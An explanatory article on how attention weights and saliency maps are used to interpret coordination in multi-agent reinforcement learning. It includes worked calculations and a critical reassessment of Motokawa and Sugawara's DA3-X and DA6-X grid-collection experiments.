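# What attention and saliency maps reveal about coordination learned by multi-agent reinforcement learning

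## Learned coordination, attention weights and saliency maps

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, by trial and error. The agent receives numerical rewards for its actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that lead to high rewards more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train in a shared environment, and the best action for each depends on what the others do. Agents that train together often learn to divide up the work, give way to one another or converge on one target. These habits exist only in the parameters of neural networks, where people cannot read them directly.

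To study learned coordination, researchers have borrowed two kinds of heatmap from work on images and language. An attention heatmap colours each part of an agent's input by its attention weight, the share a network gives that part when it combines information. A saliency map colours each part by how much the network's output responds to it. Their use on teams of agents is still limited. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) called interpretability "anecdotal" in the field.

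### Several learners, each with a partial view

The usual model of a team in training is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At every step each agent receives its own incomplete observation of the environment, and all agents choose their actions at the same moment. The environment then moves to a new state and the team receives one reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gathers the ingredients into a tuple, which in slightly plainer notation is

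$$(I,\ S,\ \{A_i\},\ \{\Omega_i\},\ T,\ O,\ R,\ H,\ \gamma)$$

Here $I$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of states, $A_i$ the actions open to agent $i$ and $\Omega_i$ the observations it can receive. The function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, $O$ the probability of each combination of observations, and $R$ the reward. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less.

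A policy is the learned function that maps what an agent has observed to the probabilities of its actions. Strictly, it should take the agent's whole history $h_i$ of actions and observations, because a single observation may leave out relevant information. Many researchers use a simpler "reactive" policy, which takes only the latest observation $o_i$. Amato warns that such a policy can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory.

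The space of possible teams is enormous even for toy problems. Take two agents with four actions, two possible observations and three steps. Each agent can face $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ different observation histories, so by Amato's counting it has $4^7 = 16{,}384$ deterministic policies, and the pair has about 268 million. Training searches this space by sampling. In a basic actor-critic method, the parameters $\psi_i$ of each policy (the "actor") move along the gradient

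$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\psi_i}\log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{Q}$ is the expected future reward after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ at joint history $\mathbf{h}$. A second network, the critic, estimates $\mathbf{Q}$. The update raises the probability of an action in proportion to the reward that tends to follow it.

The reward contains no term for yielding or for dividing the work. If agents learn to do these things, it is because doing them earned reward, and in this sense the coordination is emergent. It also depends on the order of events during training. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that each agent influences "the learning process experienced by the other agents", so once one agent tends to hold back, its partner gains by pressing ahead. Two training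 runs that differ only in their random starting point, the seed, can settle on opposite conventions. The programmer who wrote the reward knows no more than anyone else about which convention the agents learned or what triggers it.

### An agent that yields in one place only

In *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Motokawa and Sugawara (2023) trained eight agents to collect objects on a 25 × 25 grid. Each agent sees a 7 × 7 window around itself and moves up, down, left or right. It earns 1 for collecting an object of its assigned type in its assigned region and loses 1 for hitting a wall or another agent. "Type B" agents collect triangular objects in the upper-right and lower-left quarters of the map, and "Type C" agents collect them in the upper half.

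After training, the researchers staged the same scene in two places, with an identical 7 × 7 window in each. A type B agent has two triangles in view, and a type C agent stands near the closer one. In the upper-right quarter, where both agents can score from the closer triangle, the type B agent turns left towards the farther one and leaves the closer one to its teammate. In the lower-left quarter, where the type C agent gains nothing from the closer triangle, the type B agent goes right towards it.

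(It would be a mistake to call this generosity. Amato reserves the term Dec-POMDP for teams with a single shared reward, while Motokawa and Sugawara use it with a separate reward for each agent. So training selects yielding here only if it pays the agent that yields, presumably because that agent avoids a lost race or a collision.)

Call the feature on which the behaviour depends the condition, $c$. Here it is the agent's position on the map. An agent has a conditional strategy at a local observation $o$ if, for two conditions $c$ and $c'$,

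$$\pi(\cdot \mid o, c) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid o, c')$$

Taken literally the inequality is too easy to satisfy. Almost any network that receives $c$ will alter its action probabilities in the fourth decimal place when $c$ changes. A more useful quantity is the size of the difference, for instance

$$D(o) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid o, c) - \pi(a \mid o, c')\right|$$

which runs from 0 (same behaviour) to 1 (no overlap at all). Some agents estimate a value for every action and always take the highest. For them $D$ is 0 or 1 with nothing in between: the values can drift a long way with the condition, and behaviour stays as it was until their order changes.

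The network also has to receive the condition, which can arrive as a separate input, through memory or in a message from a teammate. Motokawa and Sugawara supply the agent's coordinates, which their network condenses into a trainable summary token called the "saliency vector" (which is not a saliency map). An agent with no such channel has a policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ that depends only on its current observation, so it cannot respond to the same observation differently in the two quarters, whatever its heatmap looks like.

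### How an attention layer computes its weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced attention in its current form as part of the transformer, a network for machine translation. An attention layer works on tokens, the units of its input. In translation, these are pieces of words; for a game-playing agent, they may be grid cells, objects or other agents. Each token enters the layer as a vector $x_j$, a list of numbers.

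The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices. The results are a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The query of the token that gathers information goes up against the keys of all tokens, and a good match gives a high score. The values hold the content that the layer passes on. For a gathering token $i$ the score of token $j$ is a scaled dot product:

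$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Stacking the vectors of all tokens into matrices gives the compact form in which Vaswani and colleagues wrote it, $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$.

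Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from becoming too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so without the division, vectors with many entries produce large scores. Softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, and the gradients become tiny.

This simplified example of the yielding agent uses invented numbers. The three tokens in view represent the near object to the right, the teammate beside it and the far object to the left. The agent's summary token gathers information from them with the query $(2, 0, 1, 1)$, so $d_k = 4$ and the divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 2. Each value has two entries, which contribute to the scores for moving right and left, respectively.

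| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value (right, left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near object | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| Teammate | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (−3, 1) |
| Far object | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 1) |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. Without the division by 2, the near object's weight would have been 0.867. The score for right is $0.665 \times 1 + 0.245 \times (-3) = -0.069$, and the score for left is $0.245 + 0.090 = 0.335$. The agent therefore yields by going left. Although the near object has well over twice the teammate's weight, the teammate's value vector is larger and points the other way.

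If the agent's position changes its query to $(0, 0, 2, 2)$ and everything else stays the same, the dot products become 4, 0 and 0, and the weights become 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. The score for going right is now 0.467 and the score for going left is 0.213, so the agent takes the near object. This is a conditional strategy, and it appears in the heatmap as a fall in the teammate's weight from 0.245 to 0.107.

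### Heads, layers and the residual connection

Real networks run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Networks also stack these layers. The encoder of the original transformer has six layers of eight heads, so a single input produces 48 sets of weights, and a single heatmap shows either one of those sets or an average. Averaging can hide large differences between heads. If one head gives the teammate a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, which is far from both.

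Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers, because the tokens that reach the second layer are already mixtures of the first layer's tokens. A high second-layer weight on the near object's cell may therefore reflect information about the teammate that the first layer moved there.

A residual connection also carries a token's own value past the attention step and adds it back afterwards. In Vaswani and colleagues' notation, each step returns $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$, where LayerNorm rescales the result and Sublayer is, for example, the attention computation. Whatever $x$ contained therefore reaches the next layer regardless of the attention weights. In the table's example, ignoring the rescaling, suppose the summary token itself carries $(0.6, 0)$ when the agent is in the lower-left quarter and $(0, 0)$ elsewhere. In the lower-left quarter, the score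 for right becomes $-0.069 + 0.6 = 0.531$, against 0.335 for left, so the agent stops yielding even though no attention weight has changed. A changed heatmap may therefore indicate a conditional strategy, but the absence of a change does not rule one out.

Some designers deliberately prevent an agent's own encoding from bypassing attention. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, trained simulated footballers whose policy network combines information from all teammates by attention. They excluded each agent's original encoding from the policy layers after attention, so that the policy would have to rely on the output of attention, but kept it for the critic. This makes the attention weights more informative, but it does not guarantee that players use their teammates' information, because each agent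 also attends to itself and could in principle give itself nearly all the weight.

Vaswani and colleagues remarked in passing that attention "could yield more interpretable models". This hope is understandable because the weights are positive, sum to 1 and are already computed for every decision. But the weights describe one step of the computation, whereas saliency methods start from the output.

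### Three ways to compute saliency

The oldest of the methods in use here takes the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from the linear case. If a score is $w \cdot x + b$, the size of $w_j$ measures how much input $j$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular input a linear function approximates it, and the coefficients of that function are the derivatives. Carried over from image classes to actions, with $F_a(x)$ as the network's score for action $a$ given input $x$, gradient saliency is

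$$G_j(x) = \left|\frac{\partial F_a(x)}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

Researchers conventionally compute saliency from an action's raw score rather than its softmax probability, because a drop in the score of "right" is enough to raise the probability of "left".

A gradient is local, and this can make it badly misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the saliency of the only input is 0, although moving that input from 0 to 2 is what raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ and adds up gradients along the straight line between them:

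$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_a\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

With baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the attributions of all inputs sum to $F_a(x) - F_a(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

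The method requires a choice of baseline. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. For the grid game, a natural choice is the same scene without the teammate, so that the attributions divide up the difference the teammate's presence makes to the output. With an empty grid as the baseline, they would divide up the difference made by everything on the grid.

Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one patch of an image after another with a grey square and recorded how a classifier's output changed. With $x^{(-j)}$ for the input with part $j$ blanked out,

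$$\Delta_j(x) = F_a(x) - F_a\big(x^{(-j)}\big)$$

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to agents that play video games from the screen. They blurred a small region instead of covering it, since a grey square adds its own edges and colours. They also scored the change in all actions together, as $\tfrac{1}{2}\|F(x) - F(x^{(-j)})\|^2$, where $F$ is the list of raw action scores.

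Applying that formula to the table, dropping one token at a time and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1, gives scores of 2.48 for the near object, 0.47 for the teammate and 0.002 for the far object. The agent still goes left without the near object, but without the teammate it goes right, with right scoring 0.881 and left 0.119. The token whose removal changes the output most may therefore not be the one that determines the action. A study of yielding has to measure changes in the action, or at least in the margin between two actions.

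Altering an input may also lower the score simply because the network saw nothing like the altered input in training, a problem Sundararajan and colleagues describe for images. The risk is greater when the researcher removes part of a grid's outer wall than when they remove a particular teammate, because the agent has seen many grids without that teammate but not many with a hole in the wall.

### Attention in the policy, in the critic and over messages

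Heatmaps from different studies look alike even when their attention layers do different jobs. In Motokawa and Sugawara's agents, the attention layer is part of the policy and processes the input the agent itself receives each time it chooses a move.

The best-known attention method in the field puts the layer elsewhere. Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a policy that receives only local observations and a critic that receives the observations and actions $(o_j, a_j)$ of everybody. The critic of agent $i$ computes

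$$Q_i = f_i\Big(g_i(o_i, a_i),\ \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j v_j\Big)$$

where $g_i$ encodes the agent's own observation and action, $f_i$ is a small network, and the $\alpha_j$ are attention weights over the other agents. During training the critic's estimates steer the policy updates. Afterwards the critic drops out, and each agent acts on its policy alone.

One of their tasks pairs four "rovers", which cannot see their surroundings, with four "towers", which can see both their rover and its destination and can send it one of five signals. The pairs change at random from episode to episode, and a rover loses reward in proportion to its distance from the goal. Iqbal and Sha plotted the attention weights for one rover and found them concentrated on its own tower, though nothing in the training had labelled that tower as its partner. This shows that the critic had learned which agent's information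 predicts the rover's reward. It is not evidence of how the rover steers, because the rover's policy has no attention layer and receives only the five-valued signal from the tower.

These critic weights do not always matter much, even for learning. Iqbal and Sha also trained a version with every weight fixed at $1/(N-1)$ for $N$ agents, so that the critic weighted all the other agents equally. This version did poorly on the rover task. On a navigation task it scored −1.76 per episode against −1.74 for learned attention, a difference well within the error bars, and it was also competitive on a treasure-collecting task. Iqbal and Sha suggest that when agents share their rewards, a critic has little need to focus on particular teammates. A critic heatmap from such a task could show a clear pattern that made almost no difference to what the agents learned.

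A policy and critic can respond to different parts of the input even within one network. In Greydanus and colleagues' Atari agents, the two share layers, but the regions most salient to the policy were generally very different from those most salient to the critic.

Attention can also operate on messages. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora mention earlier methods that use it to learn when agents should communicate and with whom. Their own football agents do something similar. Each player's policy uses encodings of what its teammates observe, so the team must share information throughout the match. These attention weights do affect actions at run time, but each applies to a message that compresses many things the sender observed. A weight of 0.6 on a teammate's message does not show whether the ball, an opponent or the teammate's own position made the difference.

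### Three claims a heatmap may be used to support

Suppose a heatmap of the type B agent's policy highlights the teammate's cell. The weakest conclusion someone might draw is that the network has information about the teammate's presence when it chooses an action. This is usually true, but the heatmap adds little evidence for it. Softmax gives every unmasked token a weight above zero, so the network's architecture already determines whether the information is available. With a critic's heatmap, even this conclusion can be false, as it is for the rover, whose policy never receives the tower's observation.

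A stronger claim is that the information affects the action. This means that $\Delta_j(o, c) \neq 0$ for the teammate's token $j$, and that the effect is large enough to influence which move the agent makes. Occlusion measures $\Delta_j$ directly, if the altered scene is a fair comparison. Attention weights do not, and researchers have disputed since 2019 whether they are a usable substitute. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews that dispute for language models and concludes that attention patterns can suggest hypotheses, but only intervention can establish what drives the output.

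Calling a strategy conditional requires a still stronger claim, that the effect of the information depends on the condition, so that $\Delta_j(o, c) \neq \Delta_j(o, c')$. Testing this takes four measurements, with and without the teammate in each of the two regions. In the invented example, with position acting through the query, adding the teammate lowers the score for moving right by 0.95 in the region where the agent yields and by 0.41 in the other. The teammate affects the score in both regions but changes the move only in the first. A pair of heatmaps, one from each region, covers only the two scenes that contain the teammate, and shows attention weights rather than the teammate's effect.

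## Comparing heatmaps in matched scenes

The agent that yields in one quarter of the map but not in another comes from a series of systems that Motokawa and Sugawara, at Waseda University in Tokyo, have built since 2021. They stage pairs of scenes that differ only in the condition and compare the two attention heatmaps. If the agent's move differs between the scenes, the condition must be the cause. The heatmaps are meant to explain how the condition changed the move, which is much harder to establish.

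### Testing attention against planted facts

The series began with MAT-DQN (2021), a network for agents on a patrolling task. Motokawa and Sugawara placed a transformer encoder inside a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action so that the agent can take the one with the highest estimate. They trained each agent individually and extracted the attention weights. Agents with attention coordinated better than agents with a plain DQN. Motokawa and Sugawara later wrote that their agents "would selectively identify other agents worthy of coordination".

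In a patrol task, though, nobody knows beforehand which cells a well-trained agent should weight heavily, so a heatmap can look sensible without being right. Motokawa and Sugawara's *Distributed Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Coordination against Noise* (2022) partly solved this problem by adding cells with unreliable contents and agents that merely wandered about, since the usefulness of both was known.

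The study introduced the network DA3-X (distributed attentional actor architecture), where X stands for the learning algorithm that supplies the final layers. DA3-DQN, for example, uses a deep Q-network. The agents played an object collection game of the kind described earlier.

DA3-X treats each cell of the 7 × 7 view as one token, which makes 49. It adds a fiftieth token that corresponds to no cell, the saliency vector. This token starts out as a list of trained numbers, the same for every observation. It then gathers information from the cells by attention, and only its final value goes on to the layers that choose the action. (Vision transformers, which classify images, use an extra "class token" in much the same way.)

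Attention among 50 tokens produces 50 × 50 = 2,500 weights per head, because each token has a weight for every token, including itself. The action depends only on the final value of one token, the saliency vector, so its 50 weights are the natural ones to examine. One is the weight it gives itself. The other 49 form a 7 × 7 heatmap of the agent's surroundings, which Motokawa and Sugawara averaged over four heads. If the saliency vector weighted all tokens equally, each would get 1/50, or 0.02, which is a useful baseline for the weights that follow.

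In the first noise test, the researchers flipped each entry in the border cells of the agent's view with probability 0.5. The agent was then equally likely to observe a 0 or a 1, whatever the true entry was. The best weight for such a cell is zero, and the trained agents gave these cells weights near 0.000. If each of the 24 border cells has a weight that rounds to 0.000, together they receive at most 0.012 of the attention, compared with 0.48 under equal weighting.

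A second test used graded noise, and here the average weight per cell rose from the outer ring of the view to the inner one. Multiplying by the number of cells in each ring shows where the attention went:

| Ring of the view | Cells | Average weight per cell | Total weight | Total if all tokens were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 24 | 0.006 | 0.144 | 0.48 |
| Middle | 16 | 0.018 | 0.288 | 0.32 |
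| Inner | 8 | 0.066 | 0.528 | 0.16 |

The three totals add up to 0.96, leaving 0.04 for the agent's own cell and the saliency vector. The outer ring would look almost black on a heatmap, although it accounts for about a seventh of the attention.

The graded test is weaker evidence than the coin-toss test. An agent moves one cell at a time, so the cells next to it determine whether its next move scores or ends in a collision, and they might well get the largest weights even without noise. Comparing these averages with those of agents trained on clean views would separate the effect of noise from that of distance. Distance is a less convincing explanation for weights of almost exactly zero at the border, because an object three cells away is still worth walking towards.

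The planted teammates gave a similar result. A useful teammate received a weight of 0.125, or 6.3 times the equal share, while a wandering one received 0.028, or 1.4 times. This comparison is more relevant to coordination than the one involving noisy cells, and the gap between the two weights is wide. Together, the tests show that training can teach an attention layer to give less weight to useless inputs. They show much less about what an agent does with the inputs that receive a high weight.

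### The object with more weight and the object the agent pursues

One result in the DA3-X study is evidence against reading a heatmap as a list of goals. The agent had two objects in view, a near one with a weight of about 0.124 and a far one with a weight of about 0.100. It switched its target from one object to the other between scenes, but the weights stayed the same, so in one of the scenes it was walking towards the object with the smaller weight.

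The design of the network goes some way to explain this. In the first attention layer of DA3-X, the query $q$ of the saliency vector is the same for every observation, because the vector starts from the same trained numbers. The key $k_j$ of a cell depends only on what is in that cell and where the cell lies in the view. For one head, the ratio of the two objects' weights is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{near}}}{\alpha_{\text{far}}} = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot (k_{\text{near}} - k_{\text{far}})}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

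This expression does not include a third cell. If a teammate appears elsewhere in the view, both objects may lose some weight to it, but within this head and layer they lose it in the same proportion. The proportions can differ when weights are averaged over heads, or in a second layer, where the cells have already exchanged information. Still, a rival closing in on the near object cannot make the first layer of DA3-X shift weight from that object to the far one. The shift in target has to come from what the rival's token contributes, or from the layers after attention.

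A heatmap from DA3-X can rank objects by roughly their general worth to the agent at a given distance, but it doesn't show whether the agent is about to pursue an object or leave it to another agent.

### Feeding in the condition first

Another limitation of DA3-X led to its successor. When the designers give a DA3-X agent extra information about its situation, such as its coordinates on the map, that information skips the attention layer and goes straight to the final layers. The agent can then behave differently in two places with the same local view, but the two heatmaps will be identical, so they can't explain the difference.

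DA6-X, or "distributed attentional actor architecture after conditional attention", reverses the order. It processes the condition before the local view, and Motokawa and Sugawara describe the computation in two stages. In slightly simplified notation, the first stage, called the conditional module, is

$$g_m = [\,u_m;\ x_m^1 E_m;\ \dots;\ x_m^{I_m} E_m\,] + P_m, \qquad v = \mathrm{Integrate}(\hat g_1, \dots, \hat g_M)$$

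Each of the $M$ kinds of conditional information has its own submodule $m$. The submodule cuts its input into $I_m$ patches $x_m^1, x_m^2, \dots$ and multiplies each by a learned matrix $E_m$ to turn it into a token. It puts a trainable saliency vector $u_m$ at the front of the list of tokens. The matrix $P_m$ adds information about where each patch came from. The list then passes through one or more transformer layers, and $\hat g_m$ is the saliency vector's final value. A final step merges the results of all $M$ submodules into a vector $v$, which represents the agent's situation.

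The second stage reuses that vector on the local view:

$$h = [\,\varphi(v);\ y^1 E;\ \dots;\ y^{I} E\,] + P, \qquad Q = \mathrm{Head}(\hat h)$$

Here $y^1, \dots, y^I$ are the patches of the 7 × 7 view, and $E$ and $P$ have the same roles as before. The function $\varphi$ projects $v$ to the size of the other tokens. After another set of transformer layers, the head takes only the final value $\hat h$ of the first token and computes the estimates $Q$ for the four moves.

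DA3-X is the special case with $M = 0$, where the token at the front is a fixed list of numbers. In DA6-X the token at the front depends on the condition, so its query does too. The keys of the cells in the first layer are the same in two matched scenes, because the views are the same, and any difference between the two sets of first-layer weights must have come through the query. This makes matched scenes a well-controlled comparison for this particular network. (The condition can also affect the action without passing through the weights at all, by way of the residual connection.)

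The conditional module has its own attention weights. Motokawa and Sugawara note that one could analyse them in the same way, for example to see which part of the map matters, but their comparisons focus on the local view.

### What the agents gained from knowing their position

The experiment used the 25 × 25 grid described earlier, with two agents of each of four types. Types B and C have the triangle assignments described earlier, and type C agents also collect stars in the upper half of the map. Type A agents collect stars in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and type D agents collect both kinds of object in the lower half. Two agents may therefore compete for objects in one quarter but not in another. A new object appears whenever an agent collects one, so the map always holds 20 of each kind.

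Each agent trained its own network for 5,000 episodes of 200 steps, and the researchers repeated every experiment three times. They supplied two kinds of conditional information, the agent's own position and the positions of all objects on the map. They also tried two learning algorithms, DQN and the implicit quantile network (IQN), which estimates a distribution of future rewards, whereas DQN estimates only the average. The average reward per episode in the final 100 episodes, summed over the team, was as follows:

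| Network | No extra information | Own position | Own position and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 348.64 | 282.21 | 14.60 |
| DA3-DQN | 394.76 | 397.94 | 432.20 |
| DA6-DQN | – | 449.69 | 456.05 |
| IQN | 389.94 | 147.77 | 117.73 |
| DA3-IQN | 402.16 | 407.29 | 441.15 |
| DA6-IQN | – | 452.64 | 479.61 |

The plain networks performed worse as they received more information, which Motokawa and Sugawara attribute to excessive complexity. DA3-DQN gained only about 3 points from receiving its position. With the same information, DA6-DQN scored 449.69, 13% more than DA3-DQN's 397.94, and the reported spread is about ±25 for both. Some of this gap may be due to the encoding, since the two networks received the position in different forms (a "relative view" for the baselines and a "merged view" for DA6-X).

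The breakdown of the rewards does not favour better coordination as the explanation for the gain. DA6-DQN agents that knew their position had 7.39 collisions per episode, counting walls and other agents together, only slightly fewer than the 7.66 for DA3-DQN agents that did not know theirs. (DA3-DQN agents that knew their position did worst, at 13.00.) Almost all of the improvement over the agents without position came from the number of objects collected, which rose from 402 to 457. Some of those extra objects may be due to agents yielding at the right moments. But an agent that knows where it is can also head for its own area when nothing worth collecting is in sight, without coordinating with anybody. The rewards show that DA6-X makes good use of the position but not what it uses the position for, so Motokawa and Sugawara turned to individual scenes.

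### The same view in two quarters of the map

In the main comparison, the type B agent yields only in the upper-right quarter. The researchers also staged the scene in each quarter without the type C agent, making four scenes in all. The table lists the weights they reported for DA6-DQN.

| Quarter | Type C agent in view | Reported weights | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | No | near triangle 0.177, far triangle 0.089 | right, to the near triangle |
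| Upper right | Yes | type C agent 0.128 | left, to the far triangle |
| Lower left | No | near triangle 0.229, far triangle 0.197 | right, to the near triangle |
| Lower left | Yes | type C agent 0.106 | right, to the near triangle |

The last column is enough to show that the strategy is conditional, at least for this view. The type C agent's presence reverses the move in the upper-right quarter and has no effect in the lower-left one. By the measure $D$ introduced earlier, the behaviour in the two quarters differs by 1 when the type C agent is in view and by 0 when it is absent. This test doesn't require a heatmap, so it could also be applied to an agent without an attention layer.

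The heatmaps are meant to show what happens inside the network when the agent yields. Motokawa and Sugawara argue that the type B agent has learned that coordinating with the type C agent is not worthwhile in the lower-left quarter, where that agent cannot score. They consider this policy "verified from the reduction in attention weight", which fell from 0.128 to 0.106.

The weights do show that the position reaches the attention layer, as the designers intended when they reused the saliency vector. Without the type C agent, the near triangle has 2.0 times the weight of the far one in the upper-right quarter but only 1.2 times in the lower-left. In DA3-DQN the weights were 0.238 and 0.076 in both places, a ratio of 3.1, because its design makes them the same in both.

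The fall from 0.128 to 0.106 is much weaker evidence. Although the DA6-X study does not state the patch size for the local view, its heatmaps have one weight per cell, as in DA3-X. With single-cell patches there are again 50 tokens, and the equal share is 0.02. The type C agent gets 6.4 times that share where the type B agent yields, and 5.3 times where it does not. So the type C agent has one of the larger weights in the view even in the quarter where coordination is supposedly pointless. This may be because an agent loses a point for running into another in any quarter, and a type B agent heading for the near triangle will pass close to the type C agent. The network seems to discount the wandering teammate in the DA3-X study, which received 1.4 times the equal share, but it does not seem to discount the type C agent in the lower-left quarter.

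In the same table, the far triangle's weight rises by 0.108 (from 0.089 to 0.197) between the two scenes without the type C agent, yet the agent makes exactly the same move. The shift that is supposed to explain the reversal is only 0.022. A small change in a weight can tip a close decision, but then the size of a change doesn't show how important it is. A reader who had only the heatmaps, without the arrows that mark the moves, would probably pick the wrong pair of scenes as the one where the behaviour differs.

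### A smaller share without a smaller score

Another problem with the fall in the type C agent's weight is that softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so a token's weight can fall simply because other tokens gained. Other tokens did gain in the lower-left quarter. Without the type C agent, the two triangles together have a weight of 0.266 in the upper-right quarter and 0.426 in the lower-left.

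A rough calculation shows how much of the fall this explains. Call the combined weight of the triangles $s$ when the type C agent is absent, and call that agent's weight $w$ when it is present. Suppose that its arrival changes only the token of its own cell. Then its weight relative to the rest of the view, leaving out the triangles, is

$$r = \frac{w}{1-w} \cdot \frac{1}{1-s}$$

The first factor compares the type C agent with all other tokens, and the second corrects for the proportion of those tokens that are triangles. In the upper-right quarter, $w = 0.128$ and $s = 0.266$ give $r = 0.200$. In the lower-left quarter, $w = 0.106$ and $s = 0.426$ give $r = 0.207$.

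The type C agent's weight did not fall relative to the walls and empty cells, but it fell by about half relative to the triangles. This calculation treats the published weights as if they came from a single head in a single layer, so the third decimal place is not meaningful. Even so, the explanation that the network gives less weight to a harmless rival fits the numbers no better than the explanation that it gives more weight to triangles in the lower-left quarter. If the second explanation is right, the agent might take the near triangle in that quarter because triangles there count for more in its estimates, and the type C agent's inability to score might play no role.

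Adding the same constant to every attention score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so only the ratios between tokens' weights are meaningful. A study that claims attention to a teammate fell should specify which other tokens it fell relative to.

### Seven objects out of sight

The second comparison holds the agent's position fixed and changes what lies beyond its view. For this, Motokawa and Sugawara used agents that also receive the positions of all objects on the map. A type B agent in the upper-right quarter sees two triangles at equal distances. The one on its left has a weight of 0.169 and the one on its right 0.130, and the agent goes left. When a type C agent appears on the right, it receives a weight of 0.062, and the type B agent still goes left.

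The researchers then added seven objects four cells to the right. The view extends three cells in each direction, so these objects are just outside it and the agent can know of them only through the conditional module. Now the weights are 0.172 for the left triangle and 0.179 for the right one, and the agent goes right. With the type C agent back in the scene, the right triangle has 0.178, the type C agent has 0.124, and the type B agent again goes right, alongside its rival. (The text calls these agents DA6-IQN in places, although it labels all the weights as DA6-DQN.)

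This is the more convincing of the two comparisons. The type C agent's weight doubles, from 3.1 to 6.2 times the equal share, although nothing in the visible scene has changed. The increase remains after correcting for the triangles' share, with $r$ rising from 0.09 to 0.22. The information that makes the difference is also specific, because seven extra objects on one side have an obvious bearing on which way to go, whereas a change of quarter may alter many things about how a network weights its view.

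What the doubled weight means is another matter. Motokawa and Sugawara's explanation is that the type C agent becomes a competitor once there is something on the right to compete for. That is plausible, since the type B agent is now moving into the type C agent's neighbourhood, where it also runs a greater risk of a collision. Either way, the type B agent goes towards the other agent. In the first comparison it turned away from one with practically the same weight:

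| Scene | Weight of the type C agent | What the type B agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-right quarter, near and far triangle | 0.128 | leaves the near triangle to the type C agent |
| Upper-right quarter, seven objects out of sight | 0.124 | goes the same way as the type C agent |
| Lower-left quarter, near and far triangle | 0.106 | takes the triangle next to the type C agent |
| Upper-right quarter, no objects out of sight | 0.062 | goes to the other triangle, as it does when alone |

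The rows come from two sets of agents with different inputs, so one should not read too much into their exact order. But a high weight on a teammate clearly can accompany either avoidance or pursuit. This fits the earlier worked example, in which the teammate's token counted against moving right. The weight scales a token's contribution, and the value vector sets its direction.

This freedom makes the heatmaps easy to explain after the fact. If the weight on a teammate is high and the agent yields, the researchers can say that it has recognised a partner worth coordinating with. If the weight is high and the agent presses ahead, they can say it is keeping track of a competitor. If the weight is low and the agent carries on, they can say the teammate was irrelevant. Only a low weight on a teammate whose presence reverses the agent's move would be hard to explain, and four or eight scenes offer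 few chances to observe that.

### Few scenes, chosen by hand

The great strength of matched scenes is that they control for an agent's surroundings. In ordinary play, an agent in the upper-right quarter meets different teammates, at different distances and around different clusters of objects, than it does in the lower-left. Any of these could cause a difference in average attention between the quarters. Staging the same view in both quarters removes them all, and it takes very little compute because a trained network needs only one pass per scene.

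Published comparisons use the method sparingly, although it takes little effort. Motokawa and Sugawara chose the scenes themselves and report each weight as a single number, with no spread across scenes or training runs. They could have reported more, because three repetitions with two type B agents each yield six separately trained type B networks for every setting. Networks from different random starting points may not have learned the same habit.

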